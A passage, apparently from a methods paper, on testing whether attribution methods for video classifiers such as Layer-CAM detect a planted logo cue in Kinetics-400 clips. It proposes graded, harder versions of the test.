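Frame 1 is also a poor place for the logo because Layer-CAM ranked the first frame highest in 87% of ordinary Kinetics-400 clips. It might therefore score 87% here without responding to the logo. Putting the logo in a randomly chosen frame of each clip removes this advantage. The test would also show whether READ credits the frame that contains the logo or another frame into which the network has copied it.

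A method that passes this test might still fail on natural clips. Training on the relabelled clips produces a new model, which may use the logo differently from the model under investigation. The planted cue is also unusually simple, because it is the only evidence and sits in one frame. For example, if the new model's output equals the value of the logo, the gradient for the logo is 1 and a gradient-based method passes. In the model that accepts either the box or the logo, the gradient for the same logo is zero when the box is also visible, so the method misses the logo.

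Natural evidence is often redundant in this way, and some evidence exists only in the order of the frames. A tester can come closer to natural conditions by making the planted cue harder to find at each stage, for example by fading the logo, repeating it in several frames, or making the label depend on whether the logo appears before or after the box opens. The stage at which a method stops finding the cue is a better guide to where to trust the method than a single passed test.
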